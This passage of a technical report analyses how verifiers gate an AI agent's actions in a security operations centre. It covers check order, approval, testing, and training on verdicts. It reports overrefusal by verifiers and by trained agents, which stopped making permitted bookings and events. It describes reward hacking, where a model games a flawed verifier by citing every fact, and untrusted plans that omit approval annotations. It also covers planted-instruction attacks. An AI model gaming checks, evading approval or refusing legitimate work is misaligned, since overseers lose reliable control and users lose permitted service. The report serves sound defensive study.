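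A second policy on the Kubernetes API server, the program that receives requests to change the system, also forbids scaling to zero. It would catch the converted number if the organisation applied it to the tool's account as well as the agent's. A schema check before the first policy would stop the request earlier, because the number of copies must be an integer. Schema checks should therefore run before any rule that reads an argument.

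### Why identity comes before the schema

Checks on the caller's identity and coarse permissions can run even earlier because they need almost none of the proposal. The Kubernetes documentation describes this order for the API server. The server first authenticates the caller and returns error 401 if it cannot. It then checks whether any policy allows the caller to perform the action on that kind of object, and returns error 403 if none does. Only later stages read the object's full contents.

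This order limits what an unauthorised caller can learn from error messages. Suppose the provider's verifier checked the target first and returned "no such asset" for some asset numbers and "not permitted" for others. An agent working for customer A could try numbers in turn and build a list of customer B's machines. If the permission check comes first and every refusal has the same wording, the agent learns nothing about B.

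An error about form reveals less, since an agent usually has the schema in its instructions. The provider should still keep lookups out of the schema check. The check should test whether the asset ID 4417 has the right number of digits, but not whether the asset exists, which is a fact about a customer. Rajagopalan and Rao log the reason for each rejection in enough detail for debugging, while avoiding disclosing the policy.

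The verifier can't check the caller's identity before parsing any of the request, because it has to find the credential and the name of the requested function. It should read only those two items and enforce a size limit until it has confirmed the caller's identity.

### How four systems order their checks

The published systems make different choices, partly because they protect different things:

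| System | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Agent-Lock | Clean the log text → agent writes a proposal → schema → rules on the plan and on sequences → execute, escalate or block |
| PlanTwin | Operation permitted for this type of object → disclosure budget → human approval → execute → remove sensitive details from the result → update the budget |
| Authenticated Workflows | Signature → policy identifier → policy rules → optional extra checks → execute → sign the result |
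| Kubernetes API server | Identity → coarse permission → changes to the object → form of the object → policy checks → store |

Agent-Lock's published loop has no step that identifies the caller. That may be enough for a single agent in one organisation, but the provider would have to add this step.

PlanTwin's text lists escalation to a human last, after execution, but its algorithm asks for approval before execution. Only the algorithm's order lets a person stop the action. However, the algorithm asks for approval only if the plan step carries an annotation that requires it, and in the paper's notation the annotation is part of the plan that the untrusted cloud model returns. If the model left the annotation out, the algorithm would not ask for approval, so local software should set the annotation itself.

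In Rajagopalan and Rao's design, the optional checks, which may include a language model as a judge, run only on requests that have a valid signature and that the written rules have already allowed. This order avoids running a compute-heavy model on forged requests. The optional checks can add restrictions but never remove any.

The Kubernetes sources differ on when the object is validated. The overview page puts validation after all the policy checks. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* puts it after any changes to the object but before the policy checks that can only reject. iximiuz Labs' *Tutorial on Kubernetes* also gives this second order, so the overview is probably a simplification. All three are consistent with authorisation coming before validation, the opposite of the order one would expect from Agent-Lock's loop.

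In the Kubernetes sequence, requests that only read data skip the policy checks on content. SOCs should not copy this, because reading is one of the main ways to leak a customer's data in a SOC. A log search therefore needs the full sequence of checks.

### When order cannot change the verdict

For simple checks, the order has no effect on the result. Suppose each of *n* checks returns allow, escalate or block for a proposal *p* and a set of recorded facts F. Rank the verdicts so that allow < escalate < block, and let the strictest one win:

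V(p, F) = max(c₁(p, F), …, c_n(p, F))

The final verdict is the most severe result from any check, so the order of the checks doesn't affect it. The verifier can stop at the first block, but not at an allow or an escalate, because a later check might return a more severe result. Default deny can be treated as one more check.

*ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) combines results in this way in a system that manages agents' memory and actions. The organisation sets a minimum level of oversight for each kind of action, and the final result is the stricter of that level and the outcome of the safety checks. In the paper's example, a software release passes every safety check but still goes to a human because the organisation requires approval for changes to production code.

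The proof requires that every check returns an answer, that no check changes the proposal, and that no check changes a fact that another one reads. Real verifiers can violate all three conditions.

The order of the checks also matters when one of them updates a counter. Checks on the Kubernetes API server can have side effects, and the Kubernetes documentation gives counting quota usage as the standard example. A later check may reject a request that has already been counted, so the count then needs correcting. Suppose the provider allows one isolation of the finance server per hour. At 14:00 the verifier counts a proposed isolation, then blocks it because nobody has approved it. At 14:10 the customer's manager approves the isolation, but the verifier blocks it again because the first attempt used up the quota.

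If the verifier counts only completed isolations, two proposals could both pass before either one runs, even when the quota has room for only one. The verifier should reserve a place in the quota during the check and release it if the action doesn't go ahead.

### Why a changed plan needs another check

Repairs violate the second condition. Suppose the provider's agent proposes blocking 203.0.113.7, and a check confirms that the address does not belong to a business partner. A later repair replaces the address with the range 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255, because the SOC prefers to block whole ranges. The action would now also block Customer A's payroll service at 203.0.113.20, an address the check did not cover.

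The verdict depends on whether the partner check runs before or after the repair, even though each component works correctly. If the check runs first, the verifier allows the block, which stops the payroll. If the repair runs first, the check finds the payroll service and rejects the block.

Kubernetes has the same difficulty with webhooks, which are outside programs that the API server calls to check a request. Some can modify the object, and others can only accept or reject it. Cai warns in *Admission Webhooks Configuration and Debugging Best Practices* that a modifying webhook's decision may depend on what ran before it. The server can call such a webhook again after a later change, but Cai describes this only as a best effort.

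The more reliable remedy is to separate modification from validation. In Kubernetes, the validation phase begins after the modification phase has finished, so the object will not change again. Kubernetes' *Extensible Admission Is Beta* (2018) gives the example of a rule that restricts which machines may run an application. The rule runs in both phases, so if another component changes the choice of machine after the rule has run in the first phase, it rejects the request in the second.

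The final check recommended earlier for SOCpilot's repaired plans separates the two jobs in the same way. It should also repeat the schema check, because a repair can produce an invalid field.

Rules that repair proposed actions also need tighter control than rules that only refuse them. Kubernetes (2019) notes that an organisation may want to disable modifying webhooks, or restrict who can add them, because their side effects can be confusing or dangerous. In a SOC, somebody will notice when a bad refusal rule blocks a good action, but a bad repair can create an action that nobody proposed.

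### What the order costs

If the verifier stops at the first block, order affects how long it takes. Let check *i* take time cᵢ and block a share rᵢ of the proposals that reach it. If the checks block independently of one another, the expected time is

E = c₁ + (1 − r₁)c₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)c₃ + …

Each term is the time for one check multiplied by the chance that the proposal gets that far. Here is an invented example with four checks:

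| Check | Time | Share blocked | Chance of reaching it | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | 1 ms | 5% | 100% | 1.00 ms |
| Rules on the plan | 5 ms | 10% | 95% | 4.75 ms |
| Lookups of evidence and inventory | 40 ms | 20% | 85.5% | 34.20 ms |
| Language-model judge | 2,000 ms | 10% | 68.4% | 1,368.00 ms |

The total is about 1,408 milliseconds. In the reverse order it is about 2,040, because every proposal then waits for the judge.

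To find the best order, compare two neighbouring checks. Running *i* before *j* costs cᵢ + (1 − rᵢ)cⱼ, and running *j* first costs cⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)cᵢ. The first is smaller when

cᵢ / rᵢ < cⱼ / rⱼ

So the verifier should sort the checks by time divided by the share blocked, smallest first. The ratios in the example are 20, 50, 200 and 20,000, so the table already lists the checks in the best order.

Addington and Lupascu and Lupascu both put fast checks first, which is nearly the same rule but doesn't account for how often a check blocks a proposal. If the 5-millisecond check blocked only 1 per cent of proposals, its ratio would rise to 500, and the 40-millisecond check should run before it. This would save about half a millisecond.

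Such small savings are typical among the fast checks. If the judge runs last, even the worst order of the other three adds less than 5 milliseconds. The SOC can therefore order its fast checks for security rather than speed, and can put the identity check first even if it almost never blocks anyone.

Early stopping also does not save time on proposals that no check blocks. These make up about 62 per cent of proposals in this example, and each takes 2,046 milliseconds regardless of the order of the checks. To respond faster to real attacks, the SOC could run the judge at the same time as the fast checks, although this would waste some model calls.

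The assumption that the checks are independent rarely holds. A proposal based on a planted log entry may fail both the source check and the judge, so if the source check runs first, the judge will block a smaller share of the remaining proposals. The SOC should measure each check's rejection rate on the proposals that actually reach it, and measure it again after changing the order. Human approval should come last under any reasonable figures. A five-minute review takes 300,000 milliseconds, so even if the reviewer refused half the requests, the ratio of review time to refusal rate would be 600,000.

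### Stopping early or reporting every fault

The order of the checks also affects what the log records. In the example, the judge would block 100 of the 1,000 proposals if it evaluated them all. When it runs last, it evaluates 684 and blocks about 68. A manager who counted violations from the log could wrongly conclude that the problems the judge checks for are becoming rarer, because the count fell when the SOC moved the judge.

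The Kubernetes API server rejects a request as soon as one policy check rejects it. Podala Narasimha's sample policy instead collects every reason for a denial in a set. One layer of ElephantBroker always runs, regardless of earlier verdicts, and adds all the triggered constraints to the agent's instructions.

A full list of faults helps an agent that is trying to comply. The provider's plan has several faults, including a search with no customer, a restoration in the wrong place and a block at a customer with no alert. If the verifier reported one fault at a time, the agent could need three more attempts, which would take 6 to 15 seconds at Addington's two to five seconds per reply. In the example, finishing the fast checks after the first fault takes at most 45 milliseconds.

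The verifier should stop immediately if the identity or schema check fails, because later checks would have no reliable input. After any other block, it can finish the fast checks and skip the judge and the human review. It should log all the reasons but give the agent only those it can act on, such as a missing field or a missing evidence step. It should not reveal thresholds or trust scores to the agent.

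### When a check gives no answer

If a check times out or crashes, or the inventory is offline, the first condition of the proof fails. A verifier that skips the check in effect counts it as an allow. To fail closed, the verifier must count it as a block or an escalation.

Podala Narasimha sets his policy for the Kubernetes API server to fail closed, so the server rejects a request when it cannot evaluate the policy. ElephantBroker's safety scanner instead skips scanning tools that are not installed and logs a warning, so the same agent may face stricter checks on one machine than on another.

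Rajagopalan and Rao's policy language combines the policies of the company, the department and the team, and an absent policy adds no restrictions. That is reasonable if the team never wrote a policy, but if the file failed to load, the agent gains permissions because of a fault. The verifier therefore needs a list of the policies that should be present, and should stop if one is missing.

Failing closed is risky in a SOC because an attacker who disables the inventory could then prevent every isolation. For containment actions, escalating to an analyst is better than simply blocking the action, as it was for unlisted machines. The analyst sees which fact is missing and can decide without it, under her own authority. Each check also needs a time limit, or a proposal could wait indefinitely while the attack continues.

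### A recommended sequence

The table applies this reasoning to the provider's four-step plan:

| Order | Check | Result for the provider's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity and coarse permission | The session belongs to customer A, and the agent may propose these four kinds of action |
| 2 | Schema | The search has no time range, so the plan goes back to the agent |
| 3 | Source authorisation | The outside address came from a browser name and needs a second source |
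| 4 | Data isolation | The search covers only A's logs, and the block at B waits for a release |
| 5 | Rules on actions and sequences | Evidence collection and isolation must come before the restoration |
| 6 | Approval | A's security manager decides on the isolation, and later on the restoration |
| 7 | Recheck at execution | The verifier repeats the fast checks just before each action runs |

If the verifier repairs proposals, it should do so right after the schema check and then check the result against the schema again. Steps 3 to 5 can run in any order without affecting the verdict, provided they have no side effects, but all three must come before approval. The approval screen displays the call's arguments, so a proposal containing B's data would disclose it to A's manager. Checking sources first also keeps planted evidence from reaching her as a justification, and applying the rules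 first means she doesn't have to review requests that the verifier would refuse anyway.

The verifier should return the whole plan if any step has a schema fault, because it can't test the order of steps it can't read. A fault found in a later check need not stop the whole plan. For example, if the block at B fails a later check, the search and the evidence collection can still go ahead, since neither depends on it.

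Approval takes minutes, and the facts may change in that time. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway checks a call before asking for approval, and the Kubernetes API server applies its own permissions and policies when the approved call arrives. The gateway has more context than the server, such as the user and the session, but the server's check still applies if an agent steals a password and bypasses the gateway.

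Saved verdicts can undermine the recheck. ElephantBroker saves its verdicts and returns them in under 5 milliseconds when the same tool and arguments appear again. In a SOC, it could still return a verdict that allows isolating the finance server after the maintenance window that justified it has ended. To prevent this, the provider can store each verdict with version numbers like those in Zhu and Wang's permits.

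Retries need the same treatment, because Koutidis and colleagues' system repeats a failed action after increasing delays, and the last attempt may come long after the first. If the EDR fails to isolate the finance server at 14:20 and the system tries again at 14:45, the approval that expired at 14:40 no longer covers the call, so the verifier has to send the call back to customer A's manager.

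## Testing a verifier and reading the published results

A verifier can run all seven checks in the right order and still allow bad actions or refuse good ones, so a SOC has to test it. The two fullest published tests on SOC actions are SOCpilot's, which uses real incidents, and Agent-Lock's, which uses invented ones. Both report near-perfect results, partly because of their counting methods.

### SOCpilot's 800 plans

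Barbieri and colleagues took 200 closed cases from one SOC in the financial sector. They chose cases with recorded analyst tasks and a spread of alert types, so the set does not show how common each type is. Malware accounts for 76 cases and suspicious activity for 73, and the other 51 fall into eight smaller categories.

Two models, gpt-5.2 and claude-sonnet-4-6, each wrote two plans per incident, for a total of 800. One prompt contained a line for each of the four rules, and the other left that section blank. Both prompts listed the five permitted actions and marked the ones that need approval, so the approval requirement for restoring or isolating a host appeared even in the prompt without rules.

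The verifier then checked these plans, along with the analysts' own actions on the same incidents.

| Source of the actions | Incidents with a violation | 95% interval | Restorations removed | Isolations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6, no rules in prompt | 36% | 29.7–42.9% | 65 | 8 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, rules in prompt | 87% | 81.6–91.0% | 173 | 9 |
| gpt-5.2, no rules in prompt | 54% | 47.1–60.8% | 104 | 9 |
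| gpt-5.2, rules in prompt | 47% | 40.2–53.9% | 89 | 9 |
| Analysts | 0% | 0–1.9% | 0 | 0 |

Adding the rules raised one model's violation rate by 51 percentage points and lowered the other's by seven. Averaging the two models would hide this, because the combined rate rises from 45 to 67 per cent and suggests that the rules made both worse. Barbieri and colleagues also give the size of each change as Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

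h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The result is 1.12 for claude-sonnet-4-6 and −0.14 for gpt-5.2. The researchers consider the gpt-5.2 result too small to matter in practice, although it is statistically significant by their test.

Nearly all of the change came from restorations. With the rules in the prompt, claude-sonnet-4-6 proposed 173 restorations instead of 65, while its unapproved isolations rose only from eight to nine. The study does not explain why, but two of the four rules mention restoring a host, and a model may read "collect evidence before restoring" as advice to do both.

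The models named only actions in the catalogue, as required, but broke the approval rules in a third or more of their plans.

Three reruns on the same incidents gave similar totals, with 422 to 435 unapproved restorations and 35 unapproved isolations each time. Random variation in the models' output therefore doesn't explain the results. The reruns don't show whether another SOC's incidents would produce the same rates.

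### What SOCpilot's figures measure

Only the two approval rules, R3 and R4, fired. No incident matched R1's reverse-shell pattern. All 431 plans that proposed a restoration collected evidence first, as R2 requires, even when the prompt did not contain the rule. The violation rates therefore cover unapproved restorations and isolations, and are weak evidence of how often a model would break other kinds of rule.

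The published data contained no approvals for restoration, so the verifier counted every proposed restoration as a violation. Without R3, the violation rate for each of the four sets of plans would drop to between 4 and 4.5 per cent. A model could score well by never proposing restoration.

The isolation figures have a similar explanation. The analysts' records include an isolation in 191 of the 200 incidents. For the other nine, the two models wrote 36 plans, two per model for each incident. Of these, 35 proposed an isolation, the same number that the verifier removed. In effect, R4 tested whether the analysts had also isolated the host. If the analysts had overlooked a necessary isolation, the verifier would have counted a model's good suggestion as a violation.

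The analysts' zero violation rate also follows from the method. Barbieri and colleagues did not have the SOC's approval logs, so they inferred approvals from the table that translated the analysts' task descriptions into catalogue actions. That table treated isolation as approved and never produced a restoration, so the analysts could not have broken R3 or R4 in this test. The translation was rough, since 579 of the 1,147 task matches depended on a single keyword.

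The upper limit of 1.9 per cent for the analysts comes from the Wilson interval, a standard way to express sampling error. With no violations in *n* incidents, the limit is

z² / (n + z²) = 3.84 / 203.84 ≈ 1.9%

where z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. This covers the chance that a different sample of incidents would have included a violation. It does not cover the chance that the inferred approvals are wrong, so the study provides no evidence that analysts follow approval rules better than models do.

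The claim that the verifier removed 466 actions without reducing task coverage has a related problem. If P is the plan, H the set of actions the analysts recorded and D the set of removed actions, then coverage after removal is

|(P \ D) ∩ H| / |H|

If D and H have no actions in common, removal does not change coverage. Here, the analysts had recorded none of the 466 removed actions, so coverage could not fall and precision had to rise. A more demanding test would use the SOC's real approval logs, because the verifier might then remove an action that the analysts had rightly taken.

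The study also shows a larger gap, which the verifier was not designed to find. The analysts reset administrator credentials in 191 incidents, which gave the models 764 chances to propose the same step. The models left it out 515 times (67 per cent). These plans passed because no rule requires a reset. A SOC that finds this pattern in its own cases should ask whether it needs such a rule.

The comparison between prompts is more reliable because the incidents, the verifier and the assumptions about approval were the same with and without the rules in the prompt. None of them can explain the rise from 36 to 87 per cent. A SOC should not assume that putting its policy in the prompt will make plans compliant, and it should remeasure the effect whenever it changes the model.

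### Agent-Lock's 50 synthetic cases

Addington built 50 test cases from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of botnet traffic. He put details of the traffic into invented log records like those an analyst would see in a SIEM. Twenty cases showed clear threats, fifteen were unusual but harmless, ten contained planted instructions and five had spoofed logs that implicated the organisation's own machines. The agent used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and ran five times on each case.

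| Measure | No verifier | Schema check only | Full Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a clear threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations in harmless cases | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations in planted and spoofed cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions refused | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6% |

The schema check made little difference. The full system stopped every violation but refused 6 per cent of valid actions. Addington does not report which rules blocked these actions. The refusals all came from cases with clear signs of malware, so the rate could be higher in real incidents, where the evidence is often less complete.

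The percentages are hard to interpret. The 15 planted and spoofed cases, with five runs each, make 75 runs. A rate of 22 per cent would be 16.5 runs and 18 per cent would be 13.5, but the number of runs must be whole. The 14 and 10 per cent figures for the 15 harmless cases have the same problem.

The provenance test described earlier adds to the doubt, because its eight successful attacks are hard to reconcile with the schema-only version's 18 per cent. Addington defines the violation rate as a share of the cases in each category, but the reported rates may be shares of all 50 cases. Eighteen per cent would then be nine cases, enough for the eight planted instructions and one spoofed log, and the schema-only version would have failed on nine of the 15 cases, or 60 per cent. The full system did better than the schema check under either reading, but the paper doesn't make clear by how much.

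### Separating missed violations from false blocks

A useful test reports two error rates:

miss rate = violations allowed / all violations tested

false-block rate = permitted actions blocked / all permitted actions tested

Overall accuracy does not distinguish wrongly blocked actions from missed violations. In the ToolGuardian test by Ravindran and Deochake, the language-model judge scored 75 per cent and the hand-written program 80 per cent with some of their rules removed. The judge wrongly blocked four permitted scenarios, which would have frustrated analysts, and missed one violation. The program blocked nothing wrongly but missed four violations, which would have let attacks through.

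Counting errors is harder when a verifier can return a third verdict besides allow and deny. In a separate test, ToolGuardian decided whether to admit 16 tools, half of them malicious. At its best-scoring setting, the logic-rule version rejected six malicious tools and no harmless ones, for an accuracy of 88 per cent. But it restricted all eight harmless tools, and the score counted restricted tools as admitted. A SOC that counted every escalation as an allow would hide its analysts' workload in the same way. It should report escalations separately, split into actions that needed a human and actions that did not.

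The share of proposals that break the rules also affects how many of the blocks analysts see are mistakes. Suppose the provider's agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which break the rules. A verifier with a miss rate of 5 per cent stops 19 and lets one through. If it also has Agent-Lock's false-block rate of 6 per cent, it blocks about 59 of the 980 permitted actions. About three quarters of its blocks are then mistakes, and analysts may learn to override it without looking closely.

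### A test procedure

The provider could test its verifier in five stages:

1. Collect closed cases and have two people label each proposed action as permitted or forbidden, without seeing the verifier's verdict.
2. Replay these cases and calculate the two error rates for each rule and type of action.
3. Deliberately damage the rules, one at a time, and check whether the tests detect it.
4. Change the facts between the check and the execution, and confirm that the verdict changes too.
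5. Have a person review every legitimate action that the verifier refused.

Closed cases alone won't cover rare events, so the test set also needs invented cases. Someone other than the rules' author should write these, as Ravindran and Deochake recommend for future tests of ToolGuardian. To replay plans, the provider could start from SOCpilot's released code, which accepts another SOC's anonymised cases and rules.

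**Damaging the rules.** In the third stage, which software engineers call *mutation testing*, the tester deliberately breaks a rule and reruns the tests. The tester might delete the approval rule for isolation, replace "before" with "after" in the evidence rule, or change the protected tier from 0 to 1. If every test still passes, no test covers that part of the rule. SOCpilot's 200 incidents would fail this check for R1 and R2, because neither rule fired and deleting either would have changed nothing.

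Some missing rules are harder to notice than others. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) examined an invented eight-rule policy that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls. They computed its decision for all 124,416 combinations of ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. Deleting one rule changed 2.3 to 10.1 per cent of the decisions, depending on the rule.

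For the rule that affected 2.3 per cent, the chance that 50 randomly chosen combinations would all miss the deletion is

(1 − 0.0229)⁵⁰ ≈ 31%

It would take 130 random tests to bring the chance of missing the deleted rule below 5 per cent. A single targeted test can detect the deletion if it uses a case that only that rule would block.

A SOC can also list the verifier's verdict for every combination of inputs to a small set of rules. Six actions, four asset tiers and three yes-or-no facts (maintenance window open, approval on file, evidence preserved) make 6 × 4 × 2³ = 192 combinations. A person can read the whole table in an afternoon and may spot a wrong verdict in a case that no test author thought of.

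**Changing the facts.** In the fourth stage, the tester lets an approval expire, closes a maintenance window or moves a server to a stricter tier after the verifier has allowed an action. Agent-Lock's hourly copy and its cache together could leave a tier almost two hours out of date, so the tester should make the change just after a copy and record how long the verifier keeps allowing the isolation. The tester should also take the inventory offline to confirm that the verifier escalates instead of skipping the check.

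**Reviewing refusals.** Reviewing refused actions can reveal cases where a verifier forbids what the user asked for. Before training an agent with a verifier's verdicts, Yu had the agent attempt office, banking and travel tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark and replayed its tool calls through the verifier. The verifier found a violation in 71 of the 570 attempts in which the agent completed the task. In 26 of those 71, the user had asked for the forbidden action.

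The causes were ordinary mistakes in the rules. One rule looked for 12 words that signal a request, such as "change", "schedule" and "send". A user's request to "add an event" contained none of them, so the verifier blocked the agent from creating the event. Another rule blocked a bill payment because the account number was in the bill and not in the user's message. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, turning the verifier on cut the completion rate from 64.3 to 21.4 per cent, partly because of the incomplete word list.

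A SOC could easily write a rule with the same fault. A rule that requires the word "isolate" will block an analyst's request to "cut the finance server off the network". Reviewers should record which rule caused each wrong refusal, because a few faulty rules may cause most of the wrong refusals.

### How many clean trials support a claim

Suppose a verifier catches all 50 violations in a test. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because the test could have left out the violations it misses. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

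p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 trials, p is 5.8 per cent. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 6 per cent.

| Violations tested, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The provider needs 299 trials without a miss before it can claim a miss rate of at most 1 per cent. If the verifier misses one violation, the provider needs 473 trials in total to make the same claim.

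Only trials that contain a violation count towards *n*. Agent-Lock's 20 clear threats therefore can't be used to estimate its miss rate, and its 15 planted and spoofed cases belong in the first row of the table. Running each of those 15 cases five times does not produce 75 independent cases, because the planted text and the rules stay the same even though the agent may word its proposal differently each time. If the verifier is deterministic, repeating an identical proposal adds no information.

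The calculation also assumes that future violations resemble the tested ones. This may be reasonable for an agent's accidental violations, but an attacker who finds one gap will use it every time, so no number of random trials can put an upper limit on how often a deliberate attack succeeds.

### Using verdicts to train the agent

A verifier's verdicts can also serve as training data. Yu calls his version policy-verified self-training. The agent, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, made 2,351 attempts at the AgentDojo tasks, and the verifier counted the forbidden calls in each. In its general form, the reward for an attempt is

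r = u − λv

where *u* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, *v* is the number of forbidden calls, and λ sets the penalty for each. Yu did not train on this score directly. He used its two parts to sort the attempts, and trained the agent in two steps:

1. It learned to imitate 158 attempts that had completed the task without a violation.
2. It learned from 113 pairs, each with a clean success and a failed example for the same task. The failed example contained a violation and stopped right after the first forbidden call. This method, called preference optimisation, makes the good example more likely and the bad one less likely.

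To see whether the verdicts mattered, Yu repeated the second step with bad examples chosen in other ways. He then tested each agent on tasks held back from training, with planted instructions present and the verifier off.

| Bad examples in the second step | Share containing a violation | Tasks completed | Successful attacks | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training at all | – | 35.5% | 12.4% | 37.2% |
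| None, first step only | – | 40.2% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Chosen by the verifier | 100% | 39.9% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Any failed attempt | 55% | 45.1% | 1.2% | 20.2% |
| Attempts where the attack succeeded | 54% | 40.2% | 0.4% | 22.0% |
| Failed attempts without a violation | 0% | 41.0% | 6.5% | 31.9% |

The violation rate fell as the share of bad examples that contained a violation rose, so the improvement came from the verdicts and not just from extra training. Part of the improvement carried over to new rules. Training an agent only on banking and travel tasks reduced its violation rate on office tasks from 34.8 to 16.7 per cent.

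The last column needs careful reading because the verifier that chose the training examples also measured the violations. It cannot count violations that its rules miss, and it counts its own wrong refusals as violations. The benchmark measured successful attacks independently, and by that measure training on the verifier's examples did no better than training on examples of successful attacks (0.5 against 0.4 per cent).

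Training also taught the agent to avoid some permitted actions. On the travel tasks that required a change, its completion rate fell from 64.3 per cent to zero because it stopped creating calendar events. A second model, Qwen3-4B, reduced its violations about as much, but its overall completion rate fell from 48.6 to 38.0 per cent. In a test with simulated airline customers, a similarly trained agent stopped changing bookings, so it had no violations in 60 conversations. It still passed 31.7 per cent of them.

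The agent learned some distinctions. Yu built 41 situations in which the same tool could be used on a permitted or a forbidden target. Before training, the agent made the forbidden call in 56.1 per cent of them, and afterwards in none. Its rate of permitted calls rose slightly, from 19.5 to 24.4 per cent, but after training these were all payments or emails. It made no hotel bookings and created no calendar events.

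He concludes that an agent needs examples of each guarded action in both permitted and forbidden situations. Faulty rules can remove the permitted examples. In the banking tasks, the verifier had wrongly refused the only successful legitimate payments, so none reached the training set. A SOC can correct a faulty rule in minutes, but an agent trained on that rule's verdicts would keep what it learned from them until somebody retrained it. The provider should finish its review of refusals before any training, and afterwards check how often the agent still proposes needed isolations.

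Yu recommends keeping the verifier in place after training. The verifier then had to step in on 8.8 per cent of attempts, down from 39.2 per cent, so the agent wasted less work on proposals the verifier would refuse.

### When the agent learns to exploit the verifier

Training tests a verifier harder than ordinary use does, because the agent gets a reward for every answer the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. Exploiting these mistakes is called *reward hacking*. It is usually hard to measure because nobody knows the correct score for each answer. Arunkumar and colleagues used invented policies so that they could calculate the correct scores exactly.

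Their model was given a decision to allow or block a tool call and had to explain which facts caused it. Suppose a policy blocks a call because it contains a password and goes to an outside address. A good explanation cites those two facts and no others. The exact verifier combines precision P, the share of cited facts that mattered, with recall R, the share of necessary facts that the explanation cited:

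F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

An explanation that cites eight facts, including the two that mattered, has a precision of 2/8 and a recall of 1, so its score is 0.4. A simpler verifier that checks only whether the cited facts are enough to determine the decision would give the same explanation full marks.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with about four billion parameters against the exact verifier and seven types of flawed verifier. They scored every result with the exact verifier on policies the model had not seen in training. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate training runs.

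| What the verifier rewarded | How often it preferred the worse answer | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 50% | 0.714 |
| Citing enough facts | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 13% | 0.692 |
| The exact score, with 15% of the citations misread | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The exact score, with one policy rule missing | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
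| The exact score, with some facts lumped together | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |

The trained model scored 0.940 on the verifier that rewarded citing enough facts, but its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite nearly everything. Anyone watching only the verifier's score would have thought training was going well.

Rewarding only the right decision failed for a different reason. The model nearly always stated the correct decision, so all its answers got the same reward and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The seventh flawed verifier, a language model that picked out the cited facts, did little harm, and the final score was 0.865.

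The verifier also ranked most explanations correctly here when a rule was missing. This doesn't show that missing rules are safe in a SOC, where the verifier is used to stop actions.

When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with different software and two models, rewarding "enough facts" again led to lower scores than exact training. This happened in all ten runs, and the loss was clear in seven. The loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers tried to explain the difference but could not. The experiments tested explanations of decisions rather than the choice of actions, so they don't show how much an agent in a SOC would exploit a verifier.

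They recommend auditing the verifier before using it in training. The tester writes pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, and counts how often the verifier scores the worse one higher. The tester also checks whether the verifier's scores are too high or too low on average. Among verifiers with the same number of ranking mistakes in these experiments, those that scored too generously did more damage.

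The provider could run this audit with pairs of proposals. One might block an address that appears in the firewall's records, and the other might block an address taken from a browser name but falsely list "EDR" as the source. Agent-Lock's published code could accept the second proposal. Training on such verdicts would reward the agent for writing "EDR" whatever the real source was. The agent's measured violations would fall while its evidence got worse, so the provider would need people to check a sample of the allowed actions against the original logs.
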